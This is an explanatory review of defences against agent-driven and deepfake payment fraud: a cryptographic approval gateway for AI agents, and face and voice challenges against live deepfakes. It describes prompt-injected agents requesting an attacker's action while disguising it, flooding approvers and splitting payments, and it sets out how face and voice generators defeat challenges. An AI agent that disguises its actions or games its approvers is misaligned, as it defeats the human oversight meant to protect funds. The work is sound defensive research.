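7. **Single execution.** When the agent returns with the reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and carries out its own stored copy of the request. If the agent submits different details, the gateway rejects them.

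This challenge depends on the payment, unlike the one in an ordinary login, so the same passkey can sign an approval of the payment without any change to the phone.

The gateway also formats the display so that an agent cannot easily disguise an action. It lists every recipient in the title, marks invisible characters and keeps names chosen by the agent apart from the gateway's own labels. This adds little delay: on a laptop, it took about 3.5 milliseconds to prepare an approval and about the same to verify the signature, not counting network delays or the time a person needs to decide.

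The last step ensures that the action that runs is the one that was authorized, a problem that many authorization systems leave open. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) distinguishes evidence of who an agent is, evidence that one request satisfies a policy, and evidence of what the system executed. It proposes a cryptographic proof that lets an agent show that a request complies with a policy without revealing private details, but it leaves open how to guarantee that match between authorization and execution. The gateway guarantees it by running its stored copy of the action, but only for actions that have to pass through the gateway.

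### The formal proof and its assumptions

Kodathala and colleagues checked a model of the gateway with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol over any number of sessions. In the model, the agent chooses every request and explanation, sees everything the gateway returns and can send any message it likes.

The researchers used Tamarin to prove that an action runs only if the person approved that same action beforehand, and that each approval leads to at most one execution. They also proved that anyone with the director's public key can verify which action her device signed. They tested 53 statements across seven models, including weaker designs they expected to fail, and every result was as expected.

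The proof that the person approved the action rests on three assumptions:

- The person decides from the trusted part of the display and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the person can register the first passkey for their account.
- The page that requests the signature shows the same action that the device signs.

When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. If the director believes the agent's explanation, she can approve the $250,000 payment after the agent describes it as $2,500. If the agent can register a passkey before she does, it can approve its own requests. The page must be honest because passkey devices sign a challenge without displaying it. A dishonest page could show her one payment and have her device sign another, producing a valid signature for a payment she had not seen.

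The model also shows why a prompt worded by the agent is so deceptive. In that design, the device signs the digest of the action that later runs, so the cryptography works correctly, but the person approved a different action from the one in the digest.

Like any such proof, this one applies to the model and not to every line of the real program. The model also does not cover whether people read the display.

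### Simulated attacks

The researchers then ran attacks on the gateway and on weaker designs, using software in place of the person. The weaker designs were settings of the same gateway, so a difference in results should come from the missing protection.

Some of the attacks take place after the person has approved a request. For example, the agent may change the request's details or use the same approval twice. The researchers tried four such attacks. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered only a session, and none succeeded against the full gateway. The design should produce this result, since the gateway runs its stored copy once and ignores later changes.

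Forged descriptions are harder to stop. To test them, the researchers used AgentDojo, a collection of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with malicious instructions planted in the material the agent reads. The agent requested the attacker's action but claimed to be doing what the user had asked. The table shows how often the attack succeeded across 609 combinations of task and attack. One simulated approver compared the displayed action with the task, while the other accepted the agent's text as true whenever it was on the screen.

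| Design | Approver compares action with task | Approver believes the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt worded by the agent | 54% | 54% |
| One-time code | 54% | 54% |
| Signed payee and amount only | 5% | 18% |
| Trusted display on the agent's computer | 3% | 54% |
| Full gateway | 3% | 54% |
| Full gateway without the agent's explanation | 3% | 5% |

When the approver checked, the trusted display cut the attack success rate from 54% to 3%. In the banking tasks, the rate fell from 67% to 0%. The remaining 3% all came from actions that the gateway's policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. The 609 combinations reuse only 26 malicious instructions, so the estimates are less precise than 609 independent tests would give. The 95% intervals are 42% to 65% for the agent-worded prompt and 0% to 11% for the gateway.

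The 3% is a best case, because the simulated approver knew exactly what the display should say and never overlooked a difference. The researchers also simulated an approver that reads only the main fields and misses some changes, at error rates they chose themselves, such as 20% for a change to the first part of an email address. In a smaller set of scripted attacks, forged descriptions got past this approver every time when the agent worded the prompt and 10% of the time with the gateway.

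The right-hand column shows that, for an approver that believes the agent's explanation, the full gateway was no better than a prompt worded by the agent, even though the true details were on the same screen. Removing the explanation reduced the success rate from 54% to 5%. A company that wants to protect hurried staff might therefore leave the explanation out, though staff would then have less context for judging an unusual but legitimate payment.

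Showing only the payee and amount also has a drawback, because it leaves out details such as the text of an email or an extra recipient. When the agent described the attacker's action truthfully, the less reliable approver let through 20% of attacks with this limited display and 6% with the full one. The payee and amount would be enough to reveal the fraud in the $250,000 payment, but they would not help with a request to send out confidential files.

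### Language models as approvers

Some companies already let a language model approve an agent's actions in place of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors in this role, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model read the user's original request and a description of one action, then approved or refused the action. Every model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests four times each per type of display, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

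The models caught 30% of attacks when the agent wrote the description and 98% with the trusted display. Individual models caught 13% to 52% with the agent's wording and 90% to 100% with the trusted display.

The 30% is due more to the missing information than to poor judgment. For example, the agent might send a report to the user's boss and secretly add another recipient. In one such case, all 15 models approved the request when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the full list of recipients. In another case, the agent's descriptions of an attack and a harmless request were identical, so no approver could have told them apart.

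The trusted display also made the models refuse 16% of harmless requests, whereas they refused none with the agent's wording. In preparing the test, the researchers had replaced real message text with placeholders, which were visible on the trusted display, and several models objected to sending a placeholder instead of a report. This objection accounted for 88 of the 103 wrong refusals. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%.

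The placeholders do not explain the high catch rate. If every refusal of an attack that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92% of attacks. The agent's explanation also swayed the models much less than it swayed the credulous simulated approver. Removing the explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model.

These tests are small and handmade, and an attacker could tailor a request to a particular model. The results also can't be used to estimate how people would perform, because a model reads every field each time and a busy finance director may not.

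### Where the gateway did not help

Using a second device had no measurable benefit in the experiments. A trusted display on the agent's own computer, with no phone and no signature, performed the same as the full gateway in every AgentDojo comparison and in 137 of 140 scripted ones. The other three differed only because the full gateway let people approve similar actions in advance.

A phone can still protect against malicious software on a real laptop, which might alter what the screen shows or click "approve" itself. The passkey on the phone also gives the company a signature that an auditor can check later. The simulations did not test the situation in which a second device should matter, because they were designed so that the attacker controlled the agent but never the computer's display. The argument for a second device therefore rests on the threat model and the formal proof.

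Flooding the approver with requests remained a serious problem. When the gateway had no limits, the attack succeeded every time against the less reliable approver. The researchers then limited the agent to one pending request per session and six requests a minute, and locked it out after three refusals. The attack still succeeded in 45% to 60% of sessions.

Limiting the number of attempts only partly protects against mistaken approvals. If an approver mistakenly accepts one bad request in five and the agent gets three tries, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Locking the agent out after a single refusal would reduce this to 20%, but it would also lock out an honest agent whenever the director turned down a request.

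Approving future actions in advance can reduce the number of prompts, but it magnifies careless mistakes. For the approver that misses some details, this option cut the success rate of attempts to extend an earlier approval to a new recipient from 20% to 0%. For an approver that accepts 30% of requests without reading them, the rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless tap also authorized later actions.

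The gateway cannot stop an action if its policy allows that action without a prompt. When the policy looked only at the size of each payment, an attacker could always split a large sum into small ones. A limit on the running total stopped this attack in every trial. To protect the $250,000, the company would need to limit each agent's total payments across all payees.

The researchers also simulated approvers who become less careful with every prompt. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the gateway asked for no approvals, 35% when it asked for approval of every action, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of the successful attacks under that last policy used actions that no longer needed approval. The policies ranked differently when the researchers changed their assumptions about fatigue, so these figures are not a good basis for choosing a policy.

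### Payment protocols and agent software

Some systems already tie approvals to exact actions. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user signs a mandate, a digital record of what the agent may buy, after seeing it on a trusted display. For purchases made while the user is away, an open mandate sets limits such as permitted payees and a budget. Kodathala and colleagues attacked AP2's sample software, which rejected every attempt to change a signed payee or amount.

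They found weaknesses around the signature. AP2's sample display shows a name that the merchant chooses, but the signature covers the merchant's identification number, so two different payees can look the same to the user. The budget works only if the company using AP2 keeps a running total of past payments. Otherwise, several payments can each stay within the budget but together exceed it.

Microsoft's design for approving agent actions also did well. Its digest covers the whole action, and each approval works only once. The company that installs the design has to set any limit on the number of requests, and the researchers opened 50 pending requests at once.

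General-purpose agent software offered weaker protection. The researchers examined ten packages that developers use to build or connect agents, and were able to test eight approval mechanisms for how firmly they tied an approval to an action. Three passed, one passed in part, and four let another program or person change the action after approval. The researchers also tested seven mechanisms for flooding, and none limited the number of requests within a run. Developers can add these protections, but those who rely on the standard "ask a human" feature may not realize they are missing.

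### Giving the agent its own key

The approval gateway identifies the person but gives the agent only a session token, which a thief could copy. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes giving each agent something like its own passkey. Ordinary passkeys do not suit agents because each use requires a human gesture. Many agents therefore rely on passwords and access keys that any program on the same computer can read. In a survey Ganesan cites, 53% of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to outside tools relied on such long-lived keys.

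In this design, the agent never holds a key. A separate program, the authenticator, creates a different key for each service and keeps it in secure hardware that the key can't leave. To act, the agent requests a signature from the authenticator. The software that runs the agent supplies the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't choose which site the signature is for. Web browsers protect people from copied sites in the same way.

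A valid signature does not show where a key is kept, so the service also asks for attestation. At registration, the service sends a nonce. The authenticator creates the key and returns signed evidence that describes the hardware and includes the nonce. The service checks this evidence against information from the hardware maker. The nonce prevents an attacker from reusing evidence that the computer produced earlier, perhaps before someone tampered with the computer.

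Hardware makers use different formats for this evidence, so Ganesan proposes four common levels:

- **Level 3:** The hardware isolates the agent's code as well as the keys and measures the software that runs it.
- **Level 2:** Dedicated hardware protects the keys, but the agent's software is not isolated.
- **Level 1:** The operating system protects the keys without special hardware, or a cloud provider vouches for the program.
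- **Level 0:** The keys are ordinary data in software.

A developer's laptop would typically reach level 2. The company's bank would learn that nobody can copy the key, but not whether someone had altered the agent. A suitable cloud server could reach level 3 and show that the expected software is running.

Even an unaltered agent can be misled, so the director also signs a mandate with her own passkey. It lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take and the actions that need fresh approval, and it sets an expiry date. The agent can pass a task to another agent only under a mandate no broader than its own.

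Suppose the mandate lets the agent pay known suppliers up to $5,000 and requires approval for larger payments or new payees. The agent could pay the $2,500 invoice on its own. For the $250,000 request, the authenticator would send a summary to the director's phone, and her passkey would sign a digest of that action. The bank would then check both signatures, the mandate and the attestation level before releasing the money. If the mandate allowed no new payees, the authenticator would not sign.

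The authenticator would also keep a signed record of every request it approved or refused. Each entry would include a digest of the one before it, so deleting an entry would leave a detectable gap. The company could later use the record to establish which agent acted, under whose mandate, and whether a person approved that particular payment.

Ganesan has not built a full version of the system, tested its speed or formally proved its security. Ganesan argues that the design would have blocked or contained five real incidents, but this is a judgment based on incident reports. The approval step also has problems that the gateway experiments exposed. The director's phone has to show her the same action that her passkey signs, and she may grow tired of reading requests.

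Most desktop operating systems also cannot prove which program asked for a signature. The authenticator would check whether it had launched that program, but an attacker with administrator access could defeat the check. The hardware would stop the attacker from stealing the key but not from using it on that computer for anything the mandate allows without fresh approval.

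## Laboratory tests of face challenges

The approval gateway works only if the director has already registered a passkey. Without one, a payments team may have only a video call to verify her identity, and it then relies on asking her to do something that face-swapping software can't yet copy. How well this works depends on how much real and synthetic responses differ, which only experiments can show. The experiments so far have been small, and some used software that is now several years old.

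### How a live face swap works

In a live swap, the attacker sits in front of a webcam and software changes each frame before it reaches the call. Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022), in *GOTCHA*, outline the steps that these programs share:

1. Detect: a neural network finds the face and marks key points, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth.
2. Align: the software rotates and scales the face to a standard position.
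3. Replace: another network draws the director's face with the attacker's expression.
4. Blend: the software puts the new face back in the frame, matches its color to the attacker's forehead and neck, and smooths the edge.

A virtual camera, which other programs treat as an ordinary webcam, then feeds the result into the call. This makes a live swap an injection attack. Some programs add a segmentation step to separate the face from a hand or other object in front of it. A video call looks live at about 15 frames a second. Mittal and colleagues reached 23.5 frames a second with a gaming graphics card and 1.2 with the main processor alone.

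Deepfake software works best on a face that looks straight at the camera in steady light. A 90-degree turn hides half of the facial key points, and Fortune (2022) reported that the software often warped or blurred the profile. A lack of varied training pictures made this worse. Mittal and colleagues adapted four models to video of one person, one each for looking left, right, up and down, and each model worked well mainly in its own direction. A fifth model, trained on all four directions, worked well in all of them. A head turn is therefore better protection for a director who appears only in a few frontal photographs than for one who gives filmed talks.

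A hand in front of the face caused a different problem, because a program without segmentation may treat the hand as part of the face and paint over it, making it blend into the skin or disappear. Fast movement adds flicker, because most programs draw each frame with little or no reference to earlier ones. The attacker adjusts the color matching to suit the room, so a sudden flash makes those settings wrong and can leave a visible border around the new face.

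### Kinds of challenge

Researchers have designed challenges to exploit each of these weaknesses.

| Kind | Example | What it is meant to disturb |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | Turn the head left and down | Key points, and models that learned mostly from frontal pictures |
| Expression | Smile or raise the eyebrows | The copying of the attacker's expression |
| Occlusion | Cover an eye or the mouth with a hand | Segmentation and blending |
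| Deformation | Press a finger into the cheek | Key points, which capture little about dents in the skin |
| Combined | Cover the mouth while turning left | Several steps at once |
| Light | Shine a flash, or show a pattern that reflects in the eye | Color matching and fine detail |

The verifier can vary the details, for example by asking for a turn of 45 degrees to the left and 30 degrees down, so that the attacker cannot prepare a recording. It then has to check that the person did what it asked and that the video shows no sign of synthesis. The second check is essential because a live swap copies the attacker's real movements. Software that only confirms that a head turned will accept an attacker who turns their own head while wearing the director's face.

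Some probes require nothing from the caller. *Shaking the Fake* (2024), for example, describes a method for smartphones that physically induces a controlled blur in the video and checks whether the blur is consistent. The paper reports better accuracy than six other detection methods, on a dataset that its own researchers built.

### GOTCHA and the generators of 2022

Mittal and colleagues filmed 47 participants performing eight challenges and sitting with no challenge. They then used three programs to put each participant's face on the others, which gave up to 2,162 pairs of people per challenge for each program. With the genuine recordings, the dataset contained 56,247 short videos.

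To rank the challenges, the researchers scored each fake from 0 to 100. A fake scored 100 if their software could not detect the requested action. Otherwise, the score measured how much worse the picture was than a genuine recording of the same person performing the same action. The table gives the average scores for DeepFaceLab, a program the researchers trained separately on each person.

| Challenge | Fakes in which the action was detectable | Loss of picture quality | Score |
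|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% | 10 |
| Move the head | 98% | 17% | 18 |
| Put on sunglasses | 52% | 12% | 53 |
| Flash a light | 52% | 20% | 59 |
| Change expression | 30% | 15% | 66 |
| Put on a face mask | 22% | 33% | 81 |
| Stick out the tongue | 20% | 16% | 82 |
| Press a finger into the cheek | 20% | 24% | 83 |
| Cover the face with a hand | 11% | 12% | 89 |

Covering the face with a hand scored highest for all three programs, with an average of 91, although it reduced picture quality less than a simple head movement did. The score was so high because the software could not detect the action in about nine out of ten fakes, probably because the programs lacked segmentation. The best challenge of 2022 therefore largely tested for one missing feature, and a developer could make it much less useful by adding that feature.

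Human judges also did fairly well, separating fakes from genuine videos with an AUC of 0.886. The researchers recruited 60 people, and the 43 who passed a test on spotting visual flaws each judged 45 clips, some genuine and some from the two more convincing programs. The challenges raised the judges' suspicion of DeepFaceLab fakes by 25%, but also raised their suspicion of genuine people by 12%. Flashing lights were especially confusing and led judges to mistake some real people for fakes.

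The researchers' own software reached an AUC of 0.801. Two published detectors scored 0.500 and 0.537 on the same kind of video, close to guessing, perhaps because their training data contained few videos of people covering or deforming their faces. Head movement scored below light for all three programs, so the software scores don't support the claim by Mittal and colleagues that people and software ranked the types of challenge in the same order, with light the weakest.

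These results are weak evidence of how a payments team would do on a real call. The programs altered finished recordings, so nobody measured how quickly an attacker could respond. The scores in the table also depend on a genuine recording of the same person performing the same task, which the team would not have. The scores cover all 47 participants, including the 35 whose faces were used to train the software.

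Mittal and colleagues also showed how an attacker could adapt by adding segmentation to DeepFaceLab and training it on more varied pictures for about three weeks. The new version produced fewer flaws on several challenges, especially challenges that covered the face. It needed so much footage of the target that it was more practical against celebrities than ordinary employees. In response, the researchers tried four different challenges in a row, and both people and software gave the improved fakes scores close to 90. Those scores cover only the fakes, so they do not show how many honest people the longer test would reject.

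Honest users also have to be willing to perform the challenges. For an online meeting, 25 participants rated turning the head and covering the face with a hand as the most acceptable challenges, and sticking out the tongue and flashing a light as the least acceptable.

### The Brno study

In October 2026, Firc and colleagues at Brno University of Technology published a test of more recent tools, this time with the fakes running live. Six volunteers each took part in 18 sessions, six as themselves and 12 with someone else's face, for a total of 108 sessions.

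Half of the attacks used DeepFaceLive, which runs a model already trained on a particular person. The other half used FaceFusion, which needs only a few photographs and was given four. The 24 impersonated people matched the volunteers in gender and ethnic group, since a mismatch makes a swap easier to spot. In every session, volunteers held still for two seconds, then made five to nine gestures in random order.

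The researchers scored the video with UCF, a publicly available detector whose training data included nothing from either face-swapping program. It separated attacks from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.878 while the volunteers held still. Averaging its scores across the gestures raised the AUC to 0.988, and the first five gestures alone gave 0.987. Leaving out each volunteer in turn gave values between 0.983 and 0.998, so no single volunteer was responsible for the result.

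The gestures may not account for all of this improvement. The still segment lasted only two seconds, and averaging over more video tends to make a noisy score more reliable whatever the person is doing. The study did not include a longer still recording for comparison. The results for single gestures, which involve much less averaging, showed smaller changes:

| Gesture | AUC, DeepFaceLive | AUC, FaceFusion |
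|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Head pose | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Hand over part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combined | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Head turns made fakes from both programs easier to detect, but with six volunteers the uncertainty is too large to rule out no effect. Covering part of the face made FaceFusion's fakes harder to detect, by 0.069 (95% interval 0.017 to 0.180). This was the only difference from holding still whose interval excluded zero.

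FaceFusion's optional segmentation module, which keeps the attacker's real hand in the picture, is an obvious explanation. This can't be confirmed because the study included no matching sessions with the module off.

DeepFaceLive cannot serve as the missing comparison because, although covering the face did not hurt detection there, the two programs also draw faces differently. A hand might reduce UCF's accuracy more when it appears over a FaceFusion face. Chance is another possible explanation, since the researchers made eight such comparisons without adjusting for the number. If the comparisons were independent and no gesture had any effect, at least one 95% interval would exclude zero about 34% of the time.

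The complete system combined UCF with other signals and required the user to finish every gesture in time. It accepted two of 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). Even if every session were independent, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 10% for accepted attacks and from 3% to 26% for rejected genuine sessions.

The false rejection rate is probably lower than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers excluded sessions in which someone ran out of time. A payments team would have to count those sessions as failures.

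The video quality may also have helped. The system received a 1280 × 720 webcam stream at 30 frames a second, and commercial video calls are often worse. Compression removes many of the small flaws that earlier detectors relied on, according to *A real time warning system for fake videoconferences* by Fraunhofer, a German research organization that is developing such a system.

### Response time as evidence

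A verifier can also time each response. In the Brno study, the median response was half a second slower with FaceFusion than in genuine sessions, and 0.9 seconds slower with DeepFaceLive. All six volunteers were slower with a swapped face, by 0.2 to 1.6 seconds.

Average response time over a session gave an AUC of 0.732, which fell to 0.653 for a single gesture. Both are too low for a verifier to rely on timing alone. Timing worked best when volunteers covered part of the face, where the picture helped least, and response time alone reached an AUC of 0.800. A hand over the face might therefore still be useful against FaceFusion if the verifier measures the delay and also examines the picture.

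It is unclear what causes the delay. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that InSwapper, the swap model FaceFusion used, took only 0.05 seconds to process video on a high-end gaming card. That is a tenth of the half-second gap between FaceFusion and genuine sessions. The rest could come from the segmentation module, the virtual camera, or software that has trouble recognizing a gesture on a swapped face. An attacker may be able to shorten some of these delays without a better generator. A verifier also has to measure normal response times on its own system, since a slow connection can make an honest director look like an attacker.

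### Reflections and eye movements

Some challenges check for reflections in the caller's eyes. In *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing*, Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022) briefly displayed a simple shape on the caller's screen. The cornea acts as a mirror, so a real eye should reflect the shape. They expected a synthetic eye to lack the reflection because face-swapping software did not reproduce light from the attacker's surroundings.

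The test used recordings of two people on Zoom, sitting about 30 centimeters from the screen. The shapes appeared in the real eyes but not in fakes made with DeepFaceLive or Avatarify. The result is promising, but two people are far too few to estimate how often the method would fail.

The researchers used geometry to estimate that a shape 14.5 centimeters high on a screen 30 centimeters away would produce a reflection of about 256 pixels (16 by 16) on a 720-line webcam. At 60 centimeters, the middle of the range in the Brno study, the same formula gives only about 4 by 4 pixels, which is hardly enough to recognize a shape.

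An attacker who knows the shape could also paint it onto the fake eyes. Guo and colleagues suggest using random patterns, which would be harder to anticipate, or text giving the date and time of the meeting. But the attacker knows the date and time, and the text would be unreadable in so few pixels. Newer face swaps that preserve more of the attacker's original video might keep a real reflection too, since the attacker is looking at the same screen.

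For the simulated moving-dot test, Kably took typical human reaction times from earlier research: about 150 milliseconds for the eye to start following the dot and 290 milliseconds for the pupil to respond to light. When the simulated fake lagged by 50 milliseconds, the AUC was 0.947 after one round and 0.997 after three.

These figures suggest the test could detect even a swap as fast as InSwapper, but it is poorly suited to a normal video call. A webcam running at 30 frames a second takes a picture every 33 milliseconds, so a 50-millisecond lag lasts only one and a half frames, and the network adds further delays. Kably assumes an infrared sensor with a high frame rate, which an ordinary office computer lacks.

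*DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) compared where people looked during two-person video calls with the gaze of fakes from two real-time generators, and classified 82.5% of cases correctly. The software analyzed the conversation without issuing a challenge. The researchers had to control the lighting and screen brightness, and they warn that the software could mistake people with strabismus, whose eyes do not line up, for fakes.

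### Live generators in 2026

InSwapper draws each frame separately, which can cause flicker. Newer generators produce several frames together, but until recently they were much too slow for a live call. DreamID-V, from January 2026, generates 1.8 frames a second on a high-end gaming graphics card and takes 45 seconds per batch.

By October, Luo and colleagues had turned DreamID-V into StreamingSwap, which produces 21 frames a second on the same card and processes a batch in 1.78 seconds. It is faster mainly because it redraws only the area around the face, uses fewer steps to refine the picture and draws on only a few earlier frames. It remained stable in videos up to ten minutes long.

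StreamingSwap follows the attacker's head position and lighting slightly better than InSwapper, with errors 12% and 4% lower, but its faces look less like the person they imitate. It scored 0.58 on a face-recognition scale where 1 is a perfect match, while InSwapper scored 0.74.

StreamingSwap's delay is also much longer than InSwapper's 0.05 seconds. Processing alone takes 1.78 seconds, and the software also has to wait for each batch of video to arrive. This delay would stand out more than the delays in the Brno study, so a verifier that measures response time might catch StreamingSwap even when the picture looks right. Smaller batches reduce processing to 0.59 seconds at 19 frames a second, with somewhat larger errors in head position. An attacker still has to trade speed against accuracy, but the drawbacks of choosing a more natural picture have shrunk sharply within a year.

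The evidence on turned heads is less direct. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, tested 14 methods on recordings of 1,291 people. The best method came from InsightFace, the project that distributes InSwapper. Face-recognition software matched its swaps to the right person 97% of the time in normal conditions and 95% when pose, expression or lighting changed. For four of the other methods, the match rate fell by more than 15 percentage points. These results combine several kinds of change and do not isolate full profile views. A swap that matches the right person can still contain flaws that a detector or a human would notice.

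In May 2026, 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* described a journalist's test of Haotian AI, a face-swapping program that its sellers market to scammers. The reporter watched his own face on someone else's body in a Microsoft Teams call, produced with a gaming laptop. According to an excerpt in beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*, the person wearing his face pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin "without the illusion breaking". In GOTCHA, pressing a finger into the cheek and covering the face were the two strongest challenges. One demonstration cannot show how often Haotian AI succeeds, but it shows that criminals can buy software that sometimes passes both.

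Other systems generate the attacker's whole body, which could remove the join between a fake face and a real head. *LiveAnimate* (2026) does this at about 20 frames a second, but it needs two data-center graphics processors and outputs only 480 × 480 pixels. It takes its movement from the attacker's pose, so a challenge such as pouring water or holding an unusual object may still be hard to fake. Commercial video tools are also moving toward live editing. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes Vidu S2, which can edit a live video stream frame by frame and accept new reference material while it runs.

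### How fast a challenge ages

Covering the face with a hand was the strongest challenge in the 2022 tests. A skilled team with enough footage largely overcame it after about three weeks of training. By 2026, a publicly available program offered the necessary feature as an option, and covering the face may even have helped its fakes escape detection. Head turns seem to have stayed effective longer, since they still gave some of the best results in the Brno study, although that study was too small to rank the challenges.

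A challenge may still catch poorly equipped attackers after better equipped ones can pass it. IBTimes UK's *What Is The Three-Finger Test* reports that a scammer's live fake failed when the other caller asked for three fingers in front of the face. The video spread widely as advice on spotting fakes. But Ben Colman, head of the detection company Reality Defender, said that current real-time models no longer had this weakness, according to Huntress' *Deepfake vs. the Three-Finger Test*. Colman sells a competing form of protection, but the Haotian AI demonstration supports his point. The payments team should therefore stop the $250,000 payment if the director's fingers vanish into her face, but it learns very little if they look normal.

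Nobody has measured how long these challenges usually keep working, and attackers can adopt a new program overnight. StreamingSwap cut DreamID-V's processing delay by a factor of 25 in about nine months, so a verifier that tests its challenges once a year could rely on outdated results for much of that year. It should test them whenever a major new tool appears, using the settings an attacker would choose. Fraunhofer's warning system leaves the final decision to a person, who has to ask specific questions or call back on another channel.

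## Laboratory tests of voice challenges

A phone call gives the payments team less to examine than a video call. If the caller sounds like the finance director, an employee can ask the caller to whisper or talk over music, then listen for signs that software is altering the voice. This helps only while voice-cloning software handles such sounds badly, and the main experiments used software from 2023 or earlier.

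### How live voice conversion works

An attacker can use voice conversion to impersonate the director in a live conversation. The attacker speaks, and the software keeps the words and timing but replaces the voice. The main alternative is text-to-speech software, which reads typed words aloud. According to *Expose Your Disguise* (2026), it is unsuitable for live fraud because it conveys less of the rhythm and intonation of speech.

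Zhang, Tian and Duan (2025), in *Conan*, describe a converter that works on short chunks of sound and has three main parts:

1. A content extractor works out what the attacker is saying.
2. A style encoder picks out the characteristics of the target's voice from a recording.
3. A vocoder generates new sound with the attacker's words in the target's voice.

Older converters worked best on ordinary speech because developers had trained them on it. They stored sound in a compressed form that suited speech but lost detail in singing and clapping. Humming has no words for the software to extract, and whispering barely vibrates the vocal cords, so it has almost no pitch. If someone claps while speaking, the software has to separate the voice from the clap, convert only the voice and mix the clap back in. An attacker is also unlikely to have recordings of the director humming or singing.

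### D-CAPTCHA's four tests

Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, turned these weaknesses into a screening system for phone calls, called D-CAPTCHA. Mirsky, who had proposed the similar DF-Captcha, was one of the researchers. The system records the caller stating their name. It then gives the caller a random task, such as knocking three times while introducing themselves, and plays a tone to start. It applies four tests to the answer:

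- Realism: a deepfake detector looks for distortion.
- Identity: voice-recognition software checks that the voice matches the recording from a moment earlier.
- Task completion: another program checks that the caller did what the system asked.
- Time: the answer has to begin within about one second of the tone.

The identity test stops an attacker from switching off the converter and doing the task in their own voice. It does not compare the caller with the real director, so the person receiving the call still has to recognize her. Clapping alone is a poor task because it contains no voice, so an attacker can switch off the converter and clap. Talking while clapping is better, but a skilled attacker could record the clap with a second microphone and mix it into the converted speech.

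The time test keeps out slower software that needs a whole recording before it can start, but it doesn't stop live converters. *MeanVC* (2025) reports a total delay of 0.21 seconds on a single processor core, without a graphics card. *Zero-VC* (2026) describes a converter that does not wait to hear what comes next, so its design adds less delay than the 40 to 60 milliseconds typical of similar models.

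Yasur and colleagues recorded 20 people performing nine tasks and converted the recordings with StarGANv2-VC, a 2021 program. They set each automated test to reject about 1% of genuine answers. The full system was 91% to 100% accurate, depending on the task, compared with 71% for the best detector on ordinary speech.

Most of this gain probably came from combining the tests, because the tasks did not reliably make fakes sound less real. One detector's AUC rose from 0.949 on ordinary speech to 0.978 when people clapped while talking, but fell to 0.833 when they coughed. Another detector's AUC fell from 0.952 to 0.538 on the clapping task, which is close to guessing.

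The researchers also asked 41 volunteers to rate 90 clips, a third of them real, and concluded that most volunteers could not tell real voices from fakes. StarGANv2-VC, the most convincing of five voice converters, fooled them 46% of the time. A volunteer counted as fooled if they rated a fake about as highly as real speech. Unlike a payments employee, the volunteers knew that some clips were fake.

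An attacker can also target the software that checks the answer. In *D-CAPTCHA++*, Nguyen-Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the system and tested it with adversarial audio, which has inaudible changes that mislead detection software. On average, 32% of these fakes got past the deepfake detectors and 31% got past the task checkers. Retraining both on adversarial audio cut these rates to 2.3% and 0.6%. The researchers did not test the attack over a phone network, where compression might remove the changes, and they could not guarantee that the altered audio would pass the identity test.

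### PITCH: more challenges and a newer converter

Some of the researchers behind the GOTCHA face challenges ran a much larger test with sound. For *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) recorded 100 people speaking normally and performing 20 challenges, half of them on smartphones and half on computers, which produced 18,600 genuine recordings. They then made 1.6 million fakes with FreeVC, a voice converter that needs only one sentence of the target's speech.

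Their software scored each recording on whether the speaker performed the task, how many words were lost and how natural the voice sounded. The table shows how well these scores separated fakes from genuine recordings, and how often people judged correctly without help. The researchers reported the human results only for ordinary speech and the ten challenges that worked best for the software.

| Challenge | Software, AUC | People, accuracy |
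|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary speech) | 0.56 | 52% |
| Talk over instrumental music | 0.98 | 89% |
| Cup a hand over the mouth | 0.97 | 85% |
| Say foreign words | 0.97 | 59% |
| Whisper | 0.92 | 70% |
| Talk over another voice | 0.90 | 80% |
| Speak in a high pitch | 0.86 | 85% |
| Sound happy or sad | 0.82 | 68% |
| Sing | 0.70 | not reported |
| Cough or whistle | 0.54 | not reported |
| Clap while speaking | 0.51 | not reported |

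The two columns are not directly comparable, because people heard a smaller set of especially convincing fakes. People did badly on foreign words, perhaps because they did not know how the words should sound.

The detection software could no longer use clapping to identify fakes, because FreeVC turned claps into noises that still resembled claps. People did better than the software on this challenge. Six of D-CAPTCHA's nine tasks no longer worked well a year after Yasur and colleagues published them. Mittal and colleagues assert that there will always be some sound that generators cannot reproduce, because the models do not simulate the physics of speech, but FreeVC produced noises that the software took for claps without simulating the physics of a clap.

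The ten best challenges had an average AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.744 for all the challenges. The researchers picked these ten after seeing the results, so the higher average may slightly overstate how well they work.

They then compared people, software and the two together on the convincing fakes:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72.6% |
| People who see the software's verdict | 79.4% |
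| People, unless the software is more confident | 84.5% |
| Software alone | 87.7% |

People were more accurate with the software's help, but still less accurate than the software alone. They switched to the correct answer 45% of the time when they were wrong and the software was right, and to the wrong answer 30% of the time when they were right and the software was wrong. Explaining the software's verdict made no significant difference.

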